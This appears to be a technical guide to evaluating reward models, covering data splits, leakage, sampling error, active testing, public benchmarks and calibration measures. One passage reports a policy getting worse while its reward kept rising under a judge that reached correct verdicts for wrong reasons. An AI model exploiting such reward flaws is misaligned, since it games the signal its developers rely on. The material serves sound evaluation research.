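A large reward model can memorise its training labels, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will predict new ones. To measure that, the developer has to test it on labels not used in training.

### Splits and folds

For a held-out test, the developer:

1. Splits the labelled comparisons at random, for example into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.
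2. Trains several versions of the model with different settings and keeps the one that does best on the validation part.
3. Measures that version once on the test part.

The validation score of the winning version is usually too high. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each score by about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. Versions tested on the same comparisons share many mistakes, so the real bias is smaller. A fair estimate still requires comparisons that had no influence on the choice. Christiano and colleagues used their held-out comparisons as a validation set, to set their regularisation.

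With only a few hundred labels, a tenth of them makes a very small test set. Cross-validation uses every label for testing once. With five folds, the developer:

1. Divides the comparisons into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Trains a model on four folds and tests it on the fifth.
3. Repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.
4. Averages the five scores.

The average estimates how well this way of training works with 80% of the data, but the developer normally trains the final model on all of it.

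If the developer is also tuning settings, the cross-validation has to be nested. In each outer round, the developer chooses the settings by running a separate inner cross-validation on the four training folds, and uses the remaining outer fold only to test the resulting model. With ten possible settings and five inner folds, each outer round takes 50 training runs to choose the settings and one more to train the model being tested, so all five rounds take 255 runs.

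Cross-validation is practical for a small network on top of fixed embeddings, which trains in minutes. For a reward model with billions of weights, even five runs may require too much computation, so developers usually split the data only once. A single split loses little if they have plenty of labels, since 5% of 40,000 comparisons is still a test set of 2,000. But developers can't tell from one training run how much the result would vary with another random seed.

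### Sampling error

If the test comparisons are independent, the standard error of an accuracy is:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of comparisons)

An accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 comparisons and 0.5 with 10,000.

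Two models tested on the same comparisons are easier to tell apart than these figures suggest. Suppose one scores 70% and the other 72% on the same 1,000 comparisons. If they had been tested on separate sets of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points. But suppose they give the same answer on 900 of the comparisons, and on the other 100 the better model is right 60 times and the worse one 40 times. Only those 100 comparisons affect the difference, so its standard error is 1.0 point.

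Comparisons that share a prompt aren't independent. If 1,000 comparisons come from 200 prompts with five each, and the model's errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the comparisons carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.5 points.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges notice omissions in clinical notes. They made 500 test items from 117 consultations, so many items shared a consultation. To calculate their intervals, they drew whole consultations at random with replacement, recalculated the result, and repeated this many times. They also fixed a final test set of 151 items from 47 consultations before they began an automated search for better prompts, and kept those consultations out of the search.

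### Leaks between training and test data

A random split of comparisons can put nearly the same information in the training and test sets. If ten responses to one prompt are compared in all 45 possible pairs, and a random 90% of those pairs go into the training set, both responses in practically every test pair also appear in training pairs. The model can then predict that A beats C because it has learned that A beats B and B beats C, without having learned anything that applies to a new prompt. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all 45 pairs in the same set.

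Leaks can also occur when a labeller's answer is included in the data used to predict it. Suppose three people answer by tossing coins, and someone predicts each person's answer from the majority of all three. The prediction is right 75% of the time, because each person's own answer counts towards the majority. If the prediction uses only the other two people's answers, it is right 50% of the time.

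Higashi (2026) measured a leak of this kind in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*. The study used ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged things such as faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Its model estimates a person's tastes from 10 to 20 judgements and predicts the rest. Higashi split the people into ten folds and compared the model with a baseline, the average judgement of the people in the training folds. Including the predicted person in that average would have raised the baseline's accuracy, measured mostly as a correlation between predicted and actual judgements, by about 0.03. The model's advantage over the baseline was only 0.02 to 0.04 for faces, so this leak could have hidden most of it.

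### Matching the split to the question

Developers should hold out whatever will be new when they use the model.

| Will the model work on… | Hold out |
|---|---|
| New prompts? | Every comparison for some of the prompts |
| New labellers? | Every label from some of the people |
| Responses from new models? | Every comparison that includes a response from some of the models |
| Later data? | Everything collected after a certain date |

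The choice of what to hold out can change the result a great deal. Higashi's model predicted how attractive new people would find faces with a correlation of 0.62 when the faces were in the training data. A version that works from the images reached 0.44 when the faces were also new. Accuracy can also fall sharply when a response comes from a new model, as it did in Furuta and colleagues' trial.

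New labellers may also differ from the old ones as a group. With 100 ratings per person, Higashi's model improved on a model without individual differences by 0.123 for one sample of people rating artworks. The improvement was 0.043 when it predicted how 129 other people, mostly university students in Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks. Tastes varied less within the second group, and a model trained on that group gained only 0.028, so the drop to 0.043 doesn't mean that the first model failed to transfer. Holding out random members of the first sample could not have revealed this difference between the groups.

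Holding out both labellers and prompts uses up data quickly. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the labellers and a fifth of the prompts, 72% of the labels remain for training, and only 2% come from a held-out labeller judging a held-out prompt.

When a dataset doesn't record who wrote or labelled each item, a developer can still make a demanding split from the text itself. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, trained models to recognise hate speech and grouped the posts by the models' internal representations. They then put whole groups in the test set, keeping its share of hateful posts the same as in the training set. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. On Reddit posts, F1 was about 82% with random splits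 but mostly between 0 and 25% with the hardest grouped split. They describe their splits as an approximation of the worst case, so the low scores don't predict ordinary performance. The models were also small ones of the BERT generation, and current models may lose less.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

No model can predict single votes perfectly if people disagree. Suppose that 90% of people prefer the favourite in half of the comparisons, and 60% do in the other half. A model is most accurate if it always predicts the favourite. It matches a random person's vote in 90% of the clear comparisons and 60% of the divisive ones, or 75% overall. The lowest possible log loss is the average of 0.33 for the clear half and 0.67 for the divisive half, which is 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

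Four models that all pick the favourite every time reach this ceiling on accuracy, but their log losses are very different.

| Predicted chance that the favourite wins | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on clear comparisons, 60% on divisive ones | 75% | 0.50 |
| 75% on all | 75% | 0.56 |
| 51% on all | 75% | 0.68 |
| 99% on all | 75% | 1.16 |

Accuracy depends only on which response the model rates higher, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. The model that always predicts 99% has a worse log loss than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%. A developer who needs probabilities for active learning or for finding contested comparisons should therefore report both accuracy and log loss.

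The ceiling also depends on how the developer makes the test labels. If each test label is the majority vote of five people, the ceiling in this example rises from 75% to 84%. If the developer keeps single votes but discards the divisive half, the ceiling is 90%. A model that scores 80% on a filtered dataset may therefore be worse than one that scores 72% on an unfiltered one.

In practice, nobody knows the true rates, but two independent votes per comparison are enough for a rough estimate. If two random people agree on a share A of the comparisons, then:

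A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

In the example, two people agree on 67% of comparisons, so the ceiling is between 67% and 79%. It is 67% if people are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 79% if every comparison divides them in the same proportion. The labellers in *TaP* agreed on nearly 80% of pairs, so their ceiling is between about 80% and 89%.

A model can therefore predict people's votes better than people predict one another's. It can even predict a person's answers better than their own earlier answers do, because a single answer is a noisy measure of their preference. In one of Higashi's tests, people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. The model's predictions correlated at 0.34 with each person's held-out arrangements, while different parts of the same person's arrangements correlated at 0.31 with each other.

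A model that also receives information about the labellers, such as their family income in the Pell Grant example, can exceed the ceiling.

### Why actively chosen comparisons make a biased test

Active learning collects labels on unusual comparisons, so accuracy on them differs from accuracy on typical ones. In a pool like the one above, half clear and half divisive, a model that predicts the true rates has an accuracy of 75% and a log loss of 0.50. The near-tie rule would choose only the divisive half, where the model's accuracy is 60% and its log loss is 0.67. A large-gap rule would choose the clear half and make the same model look 90% accurate.

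The safest remedy is to draw a random test set before active selection begins and exclude it from the pool the selection rule chooses from. Researchers can then use the same test set to compare several selection rules fairly. The test set requires extra labels, but these also show whether active selection is working.

The alternative is to weight each label in inverse proportion to how likely the rule was to choose it. Suppose the rule picks from the divisive half of the pool 80% of the time and from the clear half 20% of the time, and accuracy is 60% on the divisive half and 90% on the clear half. The plain average accuracy is 66%. Each half makes up 50% of the pool, so a divisive comparison should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and a clear one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 60% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 90% = 75%, which is the accuracy on the whole pool.

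These simple weights need adjusting when the learner never labels the same comparison twice, because the pool shrinks with every choice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If N is the size of the pool, M the total number of labels and q the probability with which the rule chose this comparison as its m-th, then:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

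The estimate is the average of weight × loss over the M labeled comparisons. Suppose a developer labels 100 of 1,000 comparisons. The first comparison chosen has a weight of 0.55 if the rule was twice as likely to pick it as random choice would be, and 1.90 if the rule was half as likely. When the rule chooses at random, every weight is 1.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct on average as long as every remaining comparison has some chance of being chosen. A rule that always takes the highest score breaks this condition. Choosing at random 10% of the time satisfies it but gives a poor estimate. In the same pool of 1,000, the first label would get a weight of about 9.1 if the comparison was chosen at random and 0.1 if it was chosen for its high score. With 100 labels, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the ten or so chosen at random. A better rule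 makes the probability of choosing a comparison rise gradually with its score.

Weighted training data still can't replace test data, because a model that has memorised a label will predict it well whatever weight the label has. Farquhar and colleagues also tried the weights in training, where they helped linear regression but were often useless or harmful for neural networks. A neural network's loss on its training data underestimates its loss on new data, and choosing hard examples to label partly offsets this.

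### Choosing test comparisons on purpose

Because the weights remove the bias, a developer can also choose test comparisons to make the estimate more precise. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) show that it is best to pick each item with a probability proportional to its loss. The loss depends on the unknown label, so they estimate it with the cross-entropy formula, using the probability from a second model, called a surrogate, as the soft label. If the tested model predicts 99% and the surrogate 70%, the expected loss is 1.39. If the tested model were its own surrogate, the soft label would also be 99% and the expected loss only 0.06, so the comparison would be about 25 times less likely to enter the test, even though the model's prediction may be a serious, confident mistake.

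In tests on images, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing for two simpler datasets, and about half as many for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. But when they trained a single ordinary network on only 250 images and used it as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random testing. Using a random forest as the surrogate, which takes little compute, fixed this because its mistakes were different from the network's.

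Rules that choose useful comparisons for training often work poorly for choosing test comparisons. Choosing by information gain excludes the Pell Grant comparison because the model would learn nothing from another label. A test has to include such comparisons because they add to the model's average loss on real data. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, choosing by information gain gave less precise estimates than choosing by entropy.

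Later work has reduced the computation that active testing needs. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and needs no updating as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) presents an unbiased, training-free method for models that generate text.

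An AI judge can also make a test more precise without replacing the human labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheap model's labels for the whole pool to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a reward model agrees with an AI judge on 72% of a large pool of comparisons. In a random sample of 500 that people also labelled, it agrees with the judge on 74% and with the people on 70%. The sample seems to be 2 points easier than the pool, so the corrected estimate of the reward model's agreement with people is 68%.

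Bias in the AI judge does not bias this estimate, because the judge's errors affect the sample and the pool equally on average. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the estimate from human labels and the correction. With the best size of correction, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, or 36% when ρ is 0.8. The full correction makes the estimate less precise when ρ is below about 0.5, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest using half the correction as a cautious choice. They tested the method on images and tabular data, so its value for human preferences is still unknown.

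### What public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks test reward models on comparisons that the models' developers did not collect. *RewardBench* (2024), the first to become widely used, measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher score, in subjects such as chat, reasoning and safety. When it was released, nobody knew whether its scores would predict the results of training a policy. Newer benchmarks cover long documents, images and individual users' preferences, according to the overview in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

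A benchmark is a test on new data only if its prompts are absent from the training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) presents a family of reward models trained on a dataset in which about 5,000 prompts might have overlapped with RewardBench. A search for matching runs of words flagged 5,402 prompts in the original dataset and 445 in a cleaned version. Models retrained on the cleaned version scored higher, so the overlap had not inflated the original results. Such searches miss reworded prompts. Overlap between training and test data is common, and Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several other cases, including one between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

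In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by taking about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. On most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. This format is also harder for good models, because a model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, picks it only 73% of the time (0.9³). Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

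Most of the test concerns facts, mathematics, safety and following instructions, where one response is right, so it can't measure whether a model predicts how people split over matters of taste. One part does test the size of the reward gaps, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Models do better on this part if they score all the correct answers about equally.

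### What benchmark scores predict

Scores on RewardBench 2 are a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions on mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

A reward model's score was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they started from a different language model than the policy or had trained on different prompts.

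*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with two AI judges that explain their verdicts and had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while the same policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even as its reward kept rising. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro check the judges' reasons against reference explanations.

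| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE (human preferences) | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

If a judge picks the right answer because of its bullet points, the benchmark will count the verdict as correct, but training with that judge will reward the policy for writing bullet points. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the policy (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These figures come from only a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to give the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, the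 judges' accuracies also differed by only about 3 points, so accuracy could explain little of the variation in policy quality.

A broader trial also found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much a policy improved. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to represent people's true preferences. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers measured accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak correlation.

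Their explanation is that some errors matter much more than others. If a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training will usually make both less likely. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, by preventing the policy from settling on it. Shang and colleagues therefore stopped counting an error when the wrongly favoured response scored below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with those results also stayed below 0.4.

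Benchmarks of individual preferences have similar limits. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its scores and results from picking the best response, and 0.37 for PPO. For two older benchmarks of the same kind, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.14. With only six reward models ranked, none of these values is distinguishable from zero.

Developers thus have good reason to reject a reward model with a low benchmark score, but a high score is only a weak reason to train a policy with it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself, and to apply that recipe to a language model from the same family as their policy.

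## Checking and correcting calibration

A reward model is calibrated if p, its predicted probability that the first response wins, matches how often that response does win. The first response should win 70% of the comparisons that the model puts at 70%, 90% of those it puts at 90%, and so on at every level. High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that a model is calibrated. Estimates of information gain, soft labels from AI judges, and systems that send contested comparisons to people all rely on calibration.

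### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few predictions are exactly 70%, so developers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width between 0 and 1. A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed frequency against its average prediction. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

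ECE = sum over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin × |average prediction − observed frequency|)

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 100 comparisons and records the probability it assigns to the response it scores higher. Sixty of the predictions average 0.7, and people chose the higher-scored response in 60% of those comparisons. The other forty average 0.9, and people chose the higher-scored response in 85%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Both points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident.

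A small test set inflates the ECE, because chance deviations in either direction count as errors. A perfectly calibrated model that made these 100 predictions would still have an average ECE of about 0.04, so 0.08 is only weak evidence of a problem. With 10,000 comparisons, the average would fall to about 0.004. The ECE also depends on bin width. Narrow bins are noisy because they contain few comparisons, while opposite errors can cancel out in wide bins.

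### Counting each comparison in both orders

Many datasets list the preferred response first, so the label is always 1. This makes a calibration test misleading unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose a model gives the response it scores higher a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 100 comparisons, and is right in 70 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated. But if the preferred response is always listed first, the model gives the first response a 70% chance in the 70 comparisons it gets right and a 30% chance in the other 30. The first response is preferred in all 100, so the model looks miscalibrated.

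| How the developer counts | Outcome of 70% predictions | Outcome of 30% predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner always first | 70 of 70 come true | 30 of 30 come true | 0.42 |
| Both orders | 70 of 100 come true | 30 of 100 come true | 0 |

The faulty test also rewards overconfidence. A model that made the same choices but gave each favourite a 90% probability would get an ECE of 0.34 on this test, better than the calibrated model's 0.42, although the overconfident model's real ECE is 0.20.

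*RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a copy of every comparison with the order and label reversed, which makes the reliability diagram symmetric about its centre. Overconfidence then makes the curve too flat, with points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Underconfidence makes it S-shaped. The copies add no information, so standard errors should still be based on the original number of comparisons.

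Recording the probability of the favoured response, as in the first example, works equally well and uses only probabilities above 50%. Zhou and Biyik's reliability diagrams also cover only half of the probability range. That is consistent with grouping predictions this way, although the only reason they give is that their data always list the winner second.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions:

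Brier score = average of (p − label)²

A prediction of 0.7 adds 0.09 if the first response wins and 0.49 if it loses. Like log loss, the Brier score is lowest on average when p equals the true rate, but a single mistake can never add more than 1. When the developer counts every comparison in both orders, and all predictions in a bin are equal, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + 0.25

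The calibration term is the weighted average of (average prediction − observed frequency)². Resolution is the weighted average of (observed frequency − 0.5)², which is large if the model separates clear comparisons from close ones. The 0.25 is the variance of the labels.

| Model | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
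| Predicts 70% and 90%, as in the first example | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.202 |
| Same model, corrected to 60% and 85% | 0 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.195 |

A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated when each comparison appears in both orders, because the first response then wins exactly half of the time. But the model is useless, since it never favors either response. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that grade the steps of a solution, warns that binned measures such as ECE can give good scores to models whose predictions collapse to the average in this way. ECE therefore means little without accuracy, log loss or the Brier score. In the example, nearly all of the model's advantage over constant guessing comes from resolution, and perfect recalibration would improve the score by only 0.007.

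### Matching people or matching an answer key

Papers on calibration use two targets, often without distinguishing them. One is how often people prefer a response, and the other is how often the model's choice matches a benchmark's settled answer.

Suppose that in every comparison in a test, 70% of people prefer one option, and the benchmark lists that option as the correct answer. A model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 70% has an ECE of 0 against people's votes and 0.30 against the answer key. A model that gives it 99% has an ECE of 0.29 against the votes and 0.01 against the key. Predictions near 99% make sense if the question is which of two calculations is right, but for a matter of taste they imply that about 1% of people disagree when 30% do.

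*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference probability as the share of the whole population that prefers the first response. Each label is a random draw from that population, and there is usually no "true label". The paper also allows for careless labellers, who in effect toss a coin. If 20% of labels are coin tosses and 90% of careful labellers prefer the first response, 82% of the recorded labels will favour it. A model perfectly calibrated on those labels will predict 82%, which is 8 percentage points too low for the careful labellers.

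Kohli measured calibration against both kinds of target on sentence pairs that 100 people had judged. The two error columns use slightly different formulas, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Training labels | ECE against the majority answer | ECE against the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Smoothed to 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Vote shares of 100 people | 0.098 | 0.031 |

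The model trained on real vote shares matched people best, although the first error column alone makes soft labels appear to damage calibration and vote shares appear no better than label smoothing. The model looked underconfident because it predicted 62% when 62% of people agreed, while the test used a target close to 100%.

### When the true label is a distribution

If a test set has many votes per comparison, the developer can remove most of the noise from the Brier score by using the vote share q in place of a single label. Against single votes, a prediction p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), so even a perfect prediction of 0.7 scores 0.21, whereas it would score 0 against the exact vote share. With a panel of n people, the noise term is q(1 − q)/n, or about 0.04 for five people and a q of 0.7. A developer who tests on small panels should subtract this amount before concluding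 that the model is wrong.

Vote shares also reveal errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model predicts, for each of 100 comparisons, that 70% of people will prefer the first response. In half of the comparisons 90% prefer it, and in the other half 50% do. The average is 70%, so the model is calibrated, but it is off by 20 points on every comparison. With one vote per comparison, the developer would see about 70 wins out of 100, which matches the prediction. Measured against full vote shares, the model's Brier score is 0.04, while perfect predictions would score 0. This is a failure of resolution, which is why Kohli reports resolution and calibration separately.

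### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct overconfidence after training without changing the reward model itself. Temperature scaling divides every reward gap by one positive number, T:

p = sigmoid(reward gap / T)

If predictions of 90% come true 75% of the time, the gap of 2.2 should have been 1.1, so the temperature T is 2. The same temperature also moves the other predictions closer to 50%.

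| Prediction before | Prediction with T = 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |

A T below 1 makes predictions more extreme, which corrects underconfidence. The developer chooses T by minimising log loss on held-out comparisons. This takes few labels because T is the only number to fit. In the example, 500 comparisons with a prediction of 0.9 would be enough to estimate T with a standard error of about 0.2.

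Accuracy stays the same because dividing by a positive number never changes which response has the higher score. The near-tie rule also keeps selecting the same comparisons. Rules that use the size of p(1 − p), such as D-optimal design, may select different ones.

Temperature scaling can't fully correct calibration when different bins need different temperatures. In the first example, moving 70% to 60% takes a T of about 2.1, while moving 90% to 85% takes about 1.3. The best compromise is about 1.4, which gives 64% and 82% and reduces the ECE from 0.08 to about 0.04.

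Like label smoothing, temperature scaling can't teach a model which comparisons divide people. When Kohli applied it to the model trained on majority votes, the best temperature was about 1.05. Accuracy stayed at 76.9%, the ECE against vote shares fell only from 0.090 to 0.083, and the entropy correlation rose by 0.004.

A related method, Platt scaling, multiplies the gap by a constant a and adds a second constant b. For comparisons, b should be 0. If b were 0.2, whichever of two equally good responses came first would get a 55% chance of being preferred, and the two responses' chances when listed first would add up to 110%.

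### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin on held-out data. In the first example, every prediction in the 70% bin becomes 60% and every prediction in the 90% bin becomes 85%. The method can correct any pattern of errors, but it needs enough labels in every bin. Those two frequencies have standard errors of about 6 percentage points, so the correction could easily make the predictions worse. Chance can also reverse the order of neighbouring bins, and the method removes all differences between predictions within a bin.

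Isotonic regression sorts the held-out comparisons by prediction and fits their outcomes as closely as possible with frequencies that never fall as the prediction rises. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at each of 60%, 70% and 80%, and they come true 58%, 72% and 68% of the time. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both groups 70%. Its bins are set by the data, but it needs far more labels than temperature scaling and can overfit a small set. Merging also makes different predictions equal, which may lose some information about which comparison is clearer.

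Temperature scaling is safer than more flexible methods when only a few hundred held-out labels are available. With many thousands, a developer can use a more flexible method if the reliability diagram still shows a visible curve after temperature scaling.

All these methods fit the model to whatever the held-out labels represent, so a temperature fitted to majority votes makes the model match majority votes. Actively chosen labels are as unsuitable for fitting these methods as they are for testing accuracy. The developer also needs a separate test set to check the result, and comparisons that share a prompt need to stay in the same split.

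### Calibration for rankings

Reward models often have to choose among more than two responses. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define several kinds of calibration for rankings:

- Full-rank calibration concerns the probabilities of every possible order of all the responses.
- Sub-k calibration concerns the order within every group of k responses, so sub-2 is calibration on pairs.
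- Top-k calibration concerns which responses take the first k places, and in what order.

They prove that full-rank calibration guarantees calibration on pairs and on the top place, but that neither of these guarantees the other. In one of their examples, all six orders of responses A, B and C are equally likely. A model gives a probability of 1/3 each to A–B–C and C–B–A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly gives each response a 50% chance of ranking above any other. But it gives B only a 1/6 chance of being the best, when the true chance is 1/3, and a developer who checked only pairs would miss this error.

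Thies and colleagues also tested several ranking methods on people's film ratings and on voters' rankings of six German political parties. A method that predicted each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs. Calibration became poor when they converted its predictions into a single scale of scores, as is to be expected when one scale doesn't fit everyone.

The ECE is uninformative for long rankings. Fifteen films have over a trillion possible orders, so nearly every probability is tiny and the ECE is close to zero whatever the model predicts. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs, since a model with an ECE above about 0.1 on pairs is clearly not calibrated on longer rankings either.

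They then examined reward models on the four-response prompts of RewardBench 2. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula to give each response a probability of being the best:

probability of being best = e^score / sum of e^score over the four responses

Better-calibrated reward models tended to score higher on the benchmark. The correlation was strong but varied by subject. It was strongest for safety and noticing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a small slip can make a whole answer wrong.

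The link is less surprising if most reward models are about equally overconfident, because those that are right more often will then automatically have smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy. The target is also an answer key, so the result doesn't show that accurate reward models predict how people's preferences are split. The formula in the paper's appendix may also be a problem, because it divides the reward scores by their sum without exponentiating them first. Scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 would then give the first response a probability of 100% instead of 71%, and negative scores can give impossible probabilities. The ECE values are only meaningful if the scores in that formula were already exponentiated.

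### Reported results for reward models

Published figures for calibration are hard to compare because the test sets, the targets and even the predictions differ.

| Reward model | Test set | Compared with | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward | RM-Bench Normal | Benchmark's preferred response | 2.8% |
| ArmoRM | RM-Bench Normal | Benchmark's preferred response | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, before training | RewardBench | Quality tier | 26.7% |
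| OPRM-32B | RewardBench | Quality tier | 10.6% |
| OPRM-32B with tier training | RewardBench | Quality tier | 5.2% |

The first two results come from *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a reward model on real conversations without any comparisons. An AI model read users' follow-up messages and judged how satisfied the users were with the previous answer. Only 1% of the follow-ups in a sample were openly positive and 17% were negative, so much of the work went into finding usable feedback. The final dataset had 186,000 responses, each given one of four grades, and the reward is the expected grade.

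Peng and colleagues measured the 2.8% ECE after Platt scaling, which they fitted to half of the same benchmark. It therefore shows that the difference in reward is a good guide to accuracy after calibration on labelled data from the same source, but not that the model's probabilities were right before scaling. Accuracy was 77% to 78% on all the comparisons, depending on the model's size, and rose to 87% on the half with the largest differences in score. A developer could accept the model's verdicts on that half and send the rest to people.

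*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents OPRM, which gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The calibration test sums these probabilities within three tiers (bad, normal and good) and compares them with labels verified by GPT-4o and people. An extra stage of training on tier labels cut the expected calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. But that stage used the same kind of label as the test, and the result concerns the quality of single responses, not preferences between two.

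Accuracy in this test rose from 81% to 91% with tier training. This is presumably accuracy at naming the tier, because in the paper's main results, accuracy at choosing the better of two responses on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. Better calibration on one task can therefore come with worse accuracy on another.

OPRM's preference probabilities would also need an adjustment before a pairwise test. The formula counts only cases where the first response gets a strictly higher rating. If the model is certain that two responses both deserve a 7, each gets a 0% chance of winning. Splitting the probability of a tie equally between them fixes this.

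### Other corrections called calibration

Some papers use "calibration" for changes to rewards that have little to do with observed frequencies. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of the policy's own responses to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. A response that scores higher than 80 out of 100 samples gets 0.8. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale and needs no human labels. But the 0.8 is a rank, and it doesn't mean that 80% of people prefer the response. Doubling all the reward gaps would make the predicted preference probabilities more extreme without changing any calibrated reward.

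Peng and colleagues also use "calibration" to mean that scores are comparable between prompts, so that one cut-off can filter out bad answers to every prompt. Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable in this way, because it determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A reward model can therefore predict preferences perfectly and still have no single cut-off that works across prompts.

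### Failures in subgroups

A low overall ECE can hide large errors in parts of the data. Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a 70% chance of winning in each of 200 comparisons. That response wins 55% of the time in the 100 comparisons where it came from one chatbot, and 85% of the time in the other 100. The overall win rate is 70%, so the ECE is 0, but the model is off by 15 points in both groups.

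The same happens with groups of people. In the Pell Grant comparison, a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated over all labellers but badly wrong for both poorer and richer labellers. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found errors of this kind that depended on which chatbot wrote the response. They had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to 805 questions, then compared each chatbot's average score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots. The scores generally followed the ratings, but the reward models overrated some chatbots, all of which had been through preference training. One was a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma, which sometimes scored higher than much stronger chatbots.

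Their correction uses the rating system's own formula for how often one chatbot should beat another:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − chatbot's rating) / 400))

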